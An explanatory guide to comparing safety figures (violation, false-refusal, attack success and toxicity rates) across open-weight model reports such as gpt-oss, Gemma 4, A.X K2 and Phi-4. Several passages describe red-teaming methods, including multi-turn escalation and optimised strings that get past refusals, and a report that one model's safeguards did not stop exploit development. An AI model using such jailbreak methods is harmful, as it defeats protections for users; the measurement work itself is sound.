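# Comparing the Safety Metrics That Open Model Developers Report About Their Own Models

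## The four safety metrics and when two results can be compared

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights, the trained parameters that turn an input into an output, are available for anyone to download and run. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Such models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

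Developers usually publish a technical report, model card or system card along with a model's weights. Here, "model report" means any of the three. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI says it avoided the name "system card" because other people would build these open-weight models into their own systems and choose their own safeguards. The card's safety figures therefore describe the models as downloaded, without the extra protections that OpenAI puts around its own products.

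Companies compare these figures when choosing a model. Microsoft, which ranks models for its cloud customers, suggests taking either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best model that meets a safety threshold. Developers also compare versions of their own models. OpenAI built internal tests for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) partly to compare checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators and researchers rely on published results too.

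A developer comparing two checkpoints can hold the test, settings and grading fixed, but a customer comparing two companies' reports controls none of these and often can't find out what differed. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, on benchmarks of all kinds, not only safety. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. They also looked at 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records included none. Some of those settings may be in an appendix that nobody copied into the database, but a reader would still have to look for them.

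### From a prompt to a percentage

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model produces text that it should not. The developer starts with a content policy, the written rules that say which outputs are unacceptable. It then writes 200 prompts that ask for forbidden outputs, such as a letter meant to frighten a neighbour into moving away. This fixed collection of prompts is the test set. A test set is internal if the developer keeps it unpublished and public if anyone can download it.

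The developer sends each prompt to the model under chosen settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message), the temperature (how random the choice of each word is) and a limit on the length of the answer. The model returns one response per prompt, and a judge labels each response safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a classifier trained for the purpose, or another language model with the policy in its instructions.

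In this invented case, the judge labels 12 of the 200 responses unsafe, so the violation rate is 0.06, or 6%. Another developer with the same result might report 0.94 and call it "not_unsafe", the measure that OpenAI uses for gpt-oss. A reader who put both numbers in one column would rank two identical results at opposite ends.

The division is the only step that involved no choice, and a different choice at any other step can change the result a lot. On OpenAI's older test set, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.000 for requests about non-violent illicit acts, a violation rate of 0%. On OpenAI's newer set, which has longer conversations that are closer to real use, the same model scored 0.692 in the matching category, a violation rate of about 31%.

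### What each metric counts

| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Better | Other names and forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Responses that the judge finds to break the content policy | All responses to the test set | Lower | "not_unsafe" (one minus the rate; higher is better) |
| False-refusal rate | Acceptable requests that the model declines | All acceptable requests in the test set | Lower | Over-refusal; "compliance rate" (one minus the rate; higher is better) |
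| Attack success rate (ASR) | Harmful goals for which the judge finds that a jailbreak worked | All harmful goals tried | Lower | "not_unsafe" on jailbreak prompts (one minus the rate; higher is better) |
| Toxicity score | Sum of a classifier's scores, or number of texts above a cutoff | All texts scored | Lower | Mean toxicity; share of toxic texts |

Violation rate and false-refusal rate should be read together, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero but is useless. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta wrote adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw out harmful answers, to measure the violation rate. It also wrote borderline prompts, which only look risky, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend, to measure the false-refusal rate.

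Even within that one document, the definition of a false refusal varies slightly. In one place it means refusing a harmless prompt, and in another it means failing to help although a plausible safe response exists. The second definition would also cover a flat refusal of a dubious question that had a safe partial answer. Partial answers are hard to score, and *FalseReject* (2025) offers a separate metric for them, the "useful safety rate", which sorts responses into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance. On harmful prompts, the first two count as successes, so the rate comes close to one minus a violation rate. On harmless prompts, a higher rate means fewer refusals. Readers therefore need to know which prompts were used to interpret the rate.

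The attack success rate measures the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's refusals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading. It suggests a share of attacks, but researchers report the share of goals achieved, such as obtaining a guide to building a phishing site, and one goal may get many attempts. A lower rate is better for the model, but papers that introduce jailbreaks present a higher rate as better because the inventors want their attacks to succeed.

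Labels are least dependable for attack success rates. Microsoft publishes an "attack success rate" for the models in its Foundry catalogue, using prompts from HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests. It sends the prompts directly, without an attack, so the figure is a violation rate under the definitions above. The name HarmBench covers more than one test. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, the university's HELM Safety leaderboard also uses direct requests and grades the answers with its own classifier. The original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier. OpenAI does test jailbreaks, but reports the results as "not_unsafe". Its 0.979 for gpt-oss-120b on non-violent crime prompts corresponds to an attack success rate of about 2%.

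A toxicity score comes from a classifier that estimates how offensive a text is, usually from 0 to 1. Some evaluators average the scores, while others count the share of texts above a cutoff, often the midpoint. Two sets of texts can have the same average but different shares above the cutoff. If each of 100 texts scores 0.06, the mean is 0.06 and the share above 0.5 is zero. If six texts score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is still 0.06 but the share is 6%. Microsoft also lists a result on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless sentences about minority groups. A higher result is better there because it measures how well a model recognises hate speech in the sentences it is given, not how toxic its own writing is.

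### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Once the names and directions are sorted out, two figures can go in the same column, but it is harder to tell whether the difference between them means anything. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft address this problem in a position paper, where they first separate three kinds of claim that people often confuse. In the invented example, "12 of these 200 responses broke the policy" is a descriptive claim, which can be checked by counting. "About 6% of responses to requests like these would break the policy" is an inferential claim, because it covers more than the 200 prompts. "This model is safer than one that scored 9%" is an evaluative claim, which requires the inference to hold for both models and the thing measured to be a sensible reading of "safer".

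Statistics has a pair of words for the gap between the first claim and the second. The estimate is the number that the evaluator computed. The estimand is the quantity in the wider world that the number stands for. With one response per prompt, and in slightly simplified notation:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

estimand: α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1], for prompts P drawn from D

R is the model's response to prompt P under given settings. J is the judge's verdict, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and n is the number of prompts. D is the population of requests the evaluator cares about, and s is the correct verdict under the content policy. Nobody observes D or s directly, so the test set stands in for D and J stands in for s.

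The first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must be the same kind of quantity, so that comparing them would make sense even if someone knew both exactly. Chouldechova and colleagues explain it with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Both figures measure three-year survival, so they meet this condition. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, the new treatment would have had an advantage unrelated to how well it works, because everyone alive after three years was also alive after two. Enrolling ten thousand more patients would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't fix this problem.

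Safety figures are easy to compare wrongly. An attack success rate that allows hundreds of tries per goal is not comparable with one that allows a single try. Violation rates are not comparable if one is for plain requests and the other for jailbreaks, or if one was judged under a strict content policy and the other under a lax one. The same problem can arise within a single report. A model may have a higher violation rate for hate speech than for crime only because the hate-speech prompts were harder, since test authors rarely match difficulty across categories.

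The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each estimate must accurately reflect its own estimand. Poorly chosen prompts can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can give without violating any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answers the acceptable prompts gets a worse safety score even though it behaved well. The judge can also make a measurement invalid if it mislabels one model's responses more often than another's, because the scores can then differ even when the two models are equally safe.

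The paper presents the two conditions as jointly sufficient, and treats coherence as necessary too. Validity seems to be a matter of degree. If a judge does better than chance and makes mistakes at the same rates on both models, the measured gap between them will be the wrong size, but their order will tend to be correct. Such a judge is good enough for finding out which model is safer, but not for checking a model against a fixed threshold.

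In a common-protocol test, several models get the same prompts under the same settings, and one judge scores them all. This removes many differences, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an identical procedure is neither sufficient nor always necessary to satisfy both conditions. If a developer trained one of the models on the test prompts, the test measures something else for that model. And a fair test of toxic speech in English and in French needs one definition of toxicity but different prompts.

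Their detailed argument is about jailbreaks, though they extend it to other evaluations. It carries over easily to the other three metrics, since each also depends on a sample of texts and someone's judgment of them. It doesn't apply to tests that look for a single bad output, because one dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, regardless of how often it does.

### The checks, in order

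Five questions determine whether two published figures can be compared. Asking them in order saves work, because a bad enough answer to an early one makes the later ones pointless.

1. What did each developer measure? Find the metric behind the label, its direction, the content policy and the response budget, meaning the number of responses the evaluator may draw for one goal. If a model report leaves these out, nobody can establish coherence.
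2. On which prompts? Two internal test sets may share a category name and nothing else. With a public set, check that both developers used the same version, and whether they added attacks to it.
3. Under which settings? A different system prompt or temperature can change the responses, so each figure describes a model together with its settings.
4. By which judge? Look for evidence of how often the judge is wrong, separately for each model if possible.
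5. With what error? Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of prompts, and a gap of a few points on 200 of them may be chance.

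## What open model reports disclose about their safety tests

Developers rarely answer these five questions in one place. They may describe the content policy in one section of a report, name the judge in a footnote and leave out the settings. It helps to copy the answers onto one sheet per test before comparing results. The tests need separate sheets because a developer may use different prompts and a different judge for jailbreaks than for plain requests.

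### The record sheet

The sheet has ten fields: content policy, test set and size, languages and turns, attack types, model settings, judge, cutoff, attempts per prompt, comparison models and uncertainty. A test is "multi-turn" if the user sends several messages and the model answers each one. The cutoff is the score at which a judge's rating counts as unsafe, and a judge that only answers yes or no doesn't have one. Attempts per prompt is the response budget. The uncertainty field is for confidence intervals and any evidence of how often the judge is wrong.

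*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar form for developers to fill in. It has spaces for the size of the test set, the kind of evaluator (human, language model or both), the name of the judge model and the date. The date is worth adding to the sheet because a company that hosts a judge model can update the model. The form also has a box for whether the developer repeated its safety tests after further training. But the section for benchmark results is optional, so a developer could submit a valid form without any benchmark figures.

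The table below fills in the sheet for gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and A.X K2. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4 in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and the Korean company SK Telecom describes its model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). "Blank" means the developer doesn't give the answer alongside its safety results.

| Field | gpt-oss | Gemma 4 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content policy | OpenAI's own, with results by category | Five kinds of prohibited content | Five harm domains |
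| Test set and size | Two internal sets; size blank | Blank | Internal; 224 prompts |
| Languages and turns | Language blank; newer set mostly multi-turn | Blank | Korean; 78% multi-turn |
| Attack types | Known jailbreaks, in a separate test | Blank | Conversations that build towards a harmful goal |
| Model settings | Default model; reasoning level blank | No safety filters; rest blank | Same for every model; thinking mode on and off |
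| Judge | Language models; names blank | People and automated tools; details blank | GPT-5 with a fixed rubric |
| Cutoff | Yes-or-no verdict | Blank | Yes-or-no verdict |
| Attempts per prompt | Blank | Blank | Apparently one |
| Comparison models | o4-mini, GPT-4o | Gemma 3, Gemma 3n | A.X K1, Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 |
| Uncertainty | Blank | Blank | Readers can estimate sampling error from the set size |

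A.X K2's column is nearly full, so readers can analyze its results more closely. With thinking mode off, SK Telecom measured attack success rates of 12.1% for A.X K2, 21.9% for Qwen3.5, 59.4% for its own earlier A.X K1 and 66.1% for GLM-5.1. On 224 prompts, these rates equal 27, 49, 133 and 148 successful attacks. All four rates match whole numbers of prompts, which suggests that each model got one attempt per prompt. The 12.1% rate has a sampling margin of about 4 points either way, and A.X K2's 22-prompt lead over Qwen3.5 is unlikely to be due to chance.

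The ten fields can still miss an important detail, such as which model the prompts were written to attack. SK Telecom's annotators wrote the prompts, and the company collected them at an in-house red-teaming event, where people try to make a model misbehave. If they kept the prompts that worked on A.X K1, that model's rate would be too high, and the improvement from A.X K1 to A.X K2 would look larger than it is.

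For gpt-oss, the most serious omission is the size of the test sets. The margin of error on OpenAI's 0.692 for non-violent illicit requests is around 13 points either way if the category has about 50 prompts, but just over 1 point if it has 5,000. OpenAI also doesn't state the reasoning level used in the safety tests, which users can set to low, medium or high. It does state the level for its mathematics and coding tests, and reports results at all three levels for many of them.

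Disclosed information can also mislead readers. Google DeepMind and SK Telecom each list five kinds of harm, but the lists differ. SK Telecom includes misinformation, while Google DeepMind lists child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. A made-up news story could therefore count against A.X K2 but not against Gemma 4.

### Figures on internal and public test sets

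Five more documents illustrate how much practice varies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a cybersecurity model that Cisco built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Microsoft published the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The Chinese company Moonshot published a model card for *Kimi K3* and then, in October 2026, a launch post on the Kimi website for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

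| Model | What the developer tested | Prompts or tasks | Compared with | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Policy violations, jailbreaks | Internal, with known jailbreaks added for one test | Own closed models | Rates by category |
| A.X K2 | Attacks, mostly multi-turn | Internal | Own predecessor, named rivals | Rates |
| Olmo 3 | Harmful requests, false refusals | Public | Other models | Rates |
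| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Harmful requests | Public | Itself under other settings | Rates |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (launch post) | Ability to write software exploits | Internal | A version with different training data | Rates |
| Gemma 4 | Policy violations, refusals | Blank | Own predecessors | Words |
| Phi-4 (red-team exercise) | Risky behaviour, jailbreaks | The testers' own | Own predecessors | Words |
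| Kimi K3 (model card) | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

The table leaves out Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Nemotron, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, so it illustrates the range of reporting practices but can't show how common each one is.

When an open-weight model is tested on a public set, anyone can download the model, the prompts and sometimes the judge, and repeat the test. Ai2 comes closest to making this possible. For *Olmo 3*, it used sets including HarmBench, XSTest (harmless prompts that look risky) and WildGuardTest (1,725 items). Its judge was WildGuard, a classifier that people can also download. But naming a public set isn't enough to fill in the "test set and size" field. Ai2 cut one of its sets to 300 prompts, so anyone who ran the full set would be running a slightly different test.

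The settings also affect results on a public test set. Cisco ran HarmBench on Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning in three ways. The model passed 54.25% of the time without a system prompt and 93.00% with one that contained safety instructions. The pass rate rose to 98.25% when Cisco also added Llama Guard 3, a separate model that blocks unsafe inputs and outputs, so this last figure describes two models working together. Because Cisco published all three figures, readers can use the one closest to their own setup.

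Public prompts may also leak into training data. Ai2 checked for such leaks in one of its reinforcement learning experiments, though the tests involved measured reasoning rather than safety. It trained a model with random rewards, which teach nothing useful but can bring out memorised answers. The scores didn't improve, so Ai2 concluded that it had kept the test data out of training.

Keeping a test set internal reduces the risk of leaks and keeps harmful prompts out of circulation. Both are good reasons not to publish one, but OpenAI gives neither where it describes its own. OpenAI says it plans to stop reporting results on its older set because recent models score so close to the maximum that the set no longer shows whether they are improving. That is a reason to replace the set, not to keep it private. Publishing the old prompts might do some good, since outsiders could then run them on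 other companies' models.

Incentives may also affect what developers disclose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers currently have little reason to be open about how they manage their models' risks. If so, a company that publishes a detailed but unflattering violation rate may look worse than one that publishes nothing.

### Results in words, and no results

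Google DeepMind gives no safety rate for Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says the models "produced minimal policy violations" at every size, for both text and image inputs. It also says they improved on Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n in every category of content safety and kept unjustified refusals low. The model card's wording is almost the same.

Google DeepMind tested the Gemma 4 models without safety filters, so its conclusions apply to the weights that people download. It used both automated and human evaluations, and it names the kinds of content it wants to prevent. Gemma 3 users can reasonably expect Gemma 4 to produce such content less often.

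But readers can't tell how much less often violations occur, because one developer might call a violation rate of 0.1% "minimal" and another might say the same of 3%. Google DeepMind's statement also covers models with between 2.3 billion and 31 billion parameters, which may not be equally safe. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, for example, differ by up to ten points in a single category of OpenAI's newer test. "Low" refusals are just as hard to interpret, since Google DeepMind doesn't say how many harmless prompts it tried or how risky they looked.

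Google DeepMind is far more precise about other results. It reports that the largest Gemma 4 model has a rating of 1451, with a 95% confidence interval of ±8 points, on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It lists that rating in a table with named models from other companies. It also gives speech recognition error rates to three decimal places. The company says it ran automated safety tests too, which would normally produce numbers, so it probably chose not to publish the violation rate.

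The *Phi-4 Technical Report* also describes part of Microsoft's testing in words. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is part of the company but independent of its product developers, spent two weeks posing as ordinary and hostile users to look for weaknesses in phi-4. The team found that the model behaved much like the earlier phi-3 models and had "strong defenses" against jailbreaks, encoded prompts and multi-turn attacks.

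Improvised testing can uncover problems that a fixed test set would miss. Microsoft's testers found several risky behaviours during two weeks of improvised conversations with phi-4, and the company then gave the model more safety training. The findings are harder to compare with other developers' results, because another developer can't repeat those conversations and some of the findings seem to describe a version of phi-4 that Microsoft later changed.

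One of the team's tests also shows why the "attack types" field needs detail. The testers used software to find strings of text that got past phi-3-medium's refusals, then tried them on phi-4, where they didn't work. But phi-4's weights are public, so an attacker could design strings for phi-4 itself, which it may not resist.

Moonshot's card for *Kimi K3* has no violation rate, false-refusal rate, attack success rate or toxicity score for the model. By contrast, its detailed notes on capability tests include the temperature, the reasoning effort, the software through which each model worked and, for some tests, the type of chip.

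The card gives refusal counts for other companies' models on Moonshot's internal coding test, which has 80 tasks, some involving cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 refused 3 tasks, and 10 triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards. Claude Fable 5 refused one and had 13 "fallbacks", which apparently means that another model took over. Moonshot included these counts because refusals affect the coding scores. It gives no count for Kimi K3, perhaps because there were no refusals. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret without knowing whether the tasks were acceptable.

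A model with a row of blanks may still be safe, and others may have tested it. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Kimi K3. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations or trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. This outside test fills one gap in Moonshot's card, but it doesn't provide a violation rate for hate speech or self-harm. Kimi K3.1 Pro has had more training, so its safeguards would need a new test.

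### How the comparison model limits the conclusion

A rate on an internal test set means little by itself, so readers tend to compare it with the rates of other models in the same table. The developer chooses those models and can make the same result look good or bad depending on which ones it includes.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example, although the test measured a dangerous ability and not one of the four safety metrics. Moonshot removed security-related data from the model's training, then tested how often the model could write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data. This 9.5-point difference makes the released model look safer, but it still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor,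 Kimi K3, which scored only 33% according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The 9.5-point difference measures how much the data removal achieved, and the 48-point difference measures how much the release adds to what people could already do with Moonshot's open weights. Moonshot emphasises that K3.1 Pro is less capable in this area than closed models that have been public for at least three months. That comparison is relevant to whether the release gives attackers anything new, but Maier points out that outsiders can't check it because the test is internal.

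Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it is much less useful for choosing between model families. Two companies could each report a large improvement without showing which new model is safer. A weak predecessor also makes progress look impressive. A.X K2's attack success rate is 47 points lower than A.X K1's but only about 10 points lower than Qwen3.5's, which readers know only because SK Telecom also tested rival models.

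OpenAI compares gpt-oss with o4-mini and GPT-4o, two of its own closed models. This helps customers considering a switch from OpenAI's hosted models to one they run themselves, as long as they remember that the hosted products have extra safeguards. It might also seem to allow an indirect comparison between gpt-oss and another developer's model, if that developer had tested its model against o4-mini.

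The gap between two models' safety scores can change a lot from one test to another, even when both tests come from the same company. On OpenAI's older test set, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini both scored 0.996 in a category that combined hate with threatening harassment. On the newer set, gpt-oss-120b scored 14 points higher than o4-mini on threatening harassment. A reader therefore can't assume that a gap on one company's test will carry over to another company's test.

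Comparisons with named rivals are the most useful for someone choosing a model, if the developer tests every model fairly. SK Telecom used the same settings and the same judge for every model. OpenAI was less even-handed when it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 on questions about biological threats, because it let only its own models browse the web. It disclosed the difference, so readers can allow for it. Developers may also copy rivals' scores from elsewhere. In the launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot combined its own runs with results from public leaderboards and other companies' publications.

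In the safety charts of its Llama 3 report, Meta identified competitors by number instead of name, which makes the comparison much less useful. Readers can see where Llama 3 stood in the group, but they can't tell whether its competitors were the best models of the time or weaker ones. Even someone with Meta's prompts couldn't repeat the comparison, because they wouldn't know which models to run.

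## Comparing violation rates measured on internal test sets

How often a model breaks its content policy depends on the prompt. It may refuse a blunt request for help with fraud every time, but comply one time in three when the same request comes at the end of a long conversation. A violation rate is the average of these chances over the prompts in a test set, so it depends on both the model and the test set. When two developers each use their own unpublished test set, readers can't tell how much of the difference between the two rates comes from the models and how much from the prompts.

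### The same models on two test sets

The gpt-oss model card shows how much violation rates depend on the prompts, because OpenAI tested the same four models with the same metric on both of its internal sets, the older Standard evaluation and the newer Production Benchmarks. The table gives violation rates, which are one minus OpenAI's "not_unsafe" scores, for the categories that match most closely between the two sets.

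| Category | Test set | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit requests | Standard | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| | Production | 30.8% | 34.4% | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| Violent illicit requests | Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Production | 18.3% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 36.7% |
| Self-harm, intent and instructions combined | Standard | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
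| Self-harm, intent | Production | 5.0% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Self-harm, instructions | Production | 9.0% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 26.5% |

The violation rate of gpt-oss-120b on non-violent illicit requests rises from 0% to about 31%. The other three models' rates rise by similar amounts, 33 to 41 points.

The order of the models changes too. On self-harm, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-oss-120b on the Standard set, 1.000 to 0.995. On the Production set, o4-mini scores almost nine points lower on self-harm intent (0.862 to 0.950) and slightly lower on self-harm instructions (0.901 to 0.910), though the gap for instructions is small enough to be chance. GPT-4o ties for first place on the Standard set and comes last in both Production categories.

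OpenAI calls the older set saturated because recent models score near its maximum. All four models scored 1.000 on violent illicit requests, although o4-mini and GPT-4o differed by 21 points on harder prompts. Near the maximum, a ranking can also depend on very few responses. The Standard scores for non-violent illicit requests are 1.000, 0.991 and 0.983, which match zero, one and two violations on about 116 prompts. A larger set could also produce these scores, but if the set is that small, the best and worst models differ by two responses.

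### What each content policy forbids

The same responses to the same prompts can have different violation rates under different content policies, because fewer responses violate a more permissive policy. SK Telecom and Google DeepMind, for example, list different harms in their policies.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 13 sets of company policies with a single list of risks, including 17 categories of harmful content. DeepSeek's model licence covered only five of the 17 in detail, and was narrower than the company's policy for its platform. Meta's rules were longer for its models than for its platform. "The company's policy" can therefore mean either of two documents that forbid different things. Most companies prohibited the celebration of suffering, but they worded the prohibition differently.

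Acceptable use policies mostly tell customers what they may do with a model, and the policy that a judge applies may be narrower. They still matter to people who modify open-weight models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that it is unclear how to combine two developers' policies when someone merges their models. Anyone who published a violation rate for the merged model would have to choose which policy to score it against.

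A model's answers about its own rules don't reliably establish what its policy is. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked four models the same questions about their rules in 45 categories. On copyright, DeepSeek's model listed an educational purpose among the conditions for complying, while Llama's stated rule required evidence of permission or a legitimate claim of fair use. A teacher who wanted to copy a chapter for a class might satisfy DeepSeek's rule but not Llama's. The models' behaviour also often didn't match the rules they had stated. On copyright, GPT-4.1 scored 1.00 for consistency between rule and behaviour, while DeepSeek scored 0.07 and Llama 0.08. A test should therefore score responses against a written policy rather than the model's description of its policy.

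A high violation rate on a test from outside the developer may reflect a permissive policy or poor safety training. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) gave many models the same unsafe requests and found that Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 carried out more than 90% of them without a safety prompt. The paper attributes the wide spread between models to their developers' different policies. That is plausible, but the rate alone can't show whether a developer meant to allow those answers or tried to prevent them and failed. The developer's intent may not matter much to a customer who doesn't want such answers and needs to know how often the model gives them.

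### The mix of categories

Many developers combine their categories into one overall rate, which depends on how many prompts each category has:

overall violation rate = Σ w_c × r_c

Here w_c is the share of the prompts in category c, and r_c is the model's violation rate in that category.

OpenAI's Production scores show how the share of each category in a test set can decide which model looks safer. GPT-4o has a violation rate of 11.8% on non-violent hate and 36.7% on violent illicit requests, while o4-mini has rates of 16.8% and 15.5%. In a test set that was 90% non-violent hate and 10% violent illicit requests, GPT-4o would have the lower overall rate, 14% against 17%. With equal shares, o4-mini would have the lower rate, 16% against 24%.

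Differences between categories are often much larger than that. On *SORRY-Bench*, models carried out only 9 to 11% of requests on average in the three categories they refused most: harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) tested Anthropic's Claude 3 models on the 31 risk categories that matched Anthropic's own policies. The models refused more than 90% of requests in most of these categories, but under 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries. They would look much less safe on a test set with many such requests.

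Rates by category partly solve this problem, because readers can weight each category to suit their own use. A company building a tool for schools might give self-harm and sexual content the most weight. But categories can also differ between test sets in ways their names don't show. The Standard set has two personal-data categories and the Production set has one, and OpenAI's model card doesn't explain how they correspond.

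### Difficulty and the number of turns

Even if two test sets had the same categories in the same proportions, one could have much harder prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues raise the same problem for comparing categories within one test. They would accept that comparison if the prompts came from real use, because the rates would then show how often users get each kind of bad answer.

Despite their name, OpenAI's Production Benchmarks use conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. To estimate the difference for its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final reply and used automated tools to label the results. It estimated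 that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 17.8% on the difficult harassment conversations, but OpenAI estimated that only about 0.056% of its replies in ordinary traffic would be flagged for harassment. The first rate is roughly 300 times the second. OpenAI calls the traffic method experimental and says its estimates can be significantly biased, but only an enormous bias could close that gap. The rate on difficult conversations helps OpenAI find weaknesses, while the traffic estimate is closer to what a typical user would experience.

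A developer of open-weight models may be unable to make the second estimate, because it doesn't see the conversations of people who run the model on their own computers. If the developer also hosts the model as a service, it could use conversations from that service, although those users may behave differently from people who download the weights.

The Production set is difficult partly because its conversations are long. According to OpenAI, the earlier turns typically contain bad responses from its past models. The model under test therefore has to stop a conversation that has already gone wrong, which is harder than refusing a single request.

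Developers must also choose what to count in multi-turn tests. Suppose a model gives ten responses in each of ten conversations, and in five of the conversations, one response in the middle breaks the policy. The violation rate is 5% if the developer counts responses, 50% if it counts conversations with any violation, and zero if it judges only the last response in each conversation. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI judges only the final response in its standard tests but every response in its simulated conversations about mental health.

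### Languages, and Meta's results for Llama 3

Meta found that safety training in English didn't readily carry over to other languages, so an English violation rate is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in Thai or Hindi. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it built a separate internal test set for each language, using prompts written by native speakers and some translations from English. It did the same for capabilities such as web search and questions about long documents. Each language or capability had more than 4,000 adversarial and borderline prompts in total, with a mix of single-turn and multi-turn conversations.

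This design works well for comparing models within a language but less well for comparing languages, because the native speakers may have written harder prompts in one language than in another. Translating every prompt from English would keep the requests the same across languages but would miss slurs, laws and sensitive subjects that matter only locally.

Meta plotted violation rates and false-refusal rates together and compared each competitor with a similar setup of its own. Two of the three competitors were complete systems, so their safeguards may have affected the results. Meta used these two through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and ran the third, an open model, itself.

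| Meta tested | Against | Violation rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B alone, short prompts | The open model | Significantly lower | Higher |
| Llama 3 405B with Llama Guard, short prompts | The two systems | Equal or lower in every supported language | Competitive |
| Llama 3 405B, long documents and long prompts | Competitor 2 | Lower | Lower |
| Llama 3 405B, long documents and long prompts | Competitor 1 | Significantly lower | Higher |
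| Llama 3 405B, web search | Competitor 1 | Significantly lower | Slightly higher |

In three of the five comparisons, Llama 3 was safer but also refused more acceptable requests.

Meta also reported how Llama Guard, its separate safety filter, changed the results in English. With the filter on both inputs and outputs, violation rates fell by between 59% and 100% in every category except indiscriminate weapons, where the rate stayed the same. False refusals slightly more than doubled. These are relative changes, so a fall of 100% could mean that violations went from one to zero or from fifty to zero.

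Meta said it left its competitors unnamed because outsiders couldn't reproduce results from an internal test set. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't require anonymity. SK Telecom named the rivals it tested on its own internal set, which at least lets those companies dispute the results.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed them

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it creates the same bias that may have raised A.X K1's attack success rate.

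An invented example shows how large the bias can be. An old model and a new one each break the policy on 100 of 1,000 prompts, so they are equally safe on the full set, but they have only 40 of those failures in common. If the developer keeps only the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the old model has a violation rate of 100% and the new one has 40%. If the developer keeps only the new model's failures instead, the rates are reversed.

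The same effect may explain part of gpt-oss's lead on the Production set. If OpenAI chose cases that o4-mini or GPT-4o had failed, those two models would do worse there than on a neutral set of equal difficulty. OpenAI doesn't name the models whose failures it used, so readers can't estimate how large the effect is. OpenAI acknowledges the problem for a jailbreak test in its later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it expected older models to do worse because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

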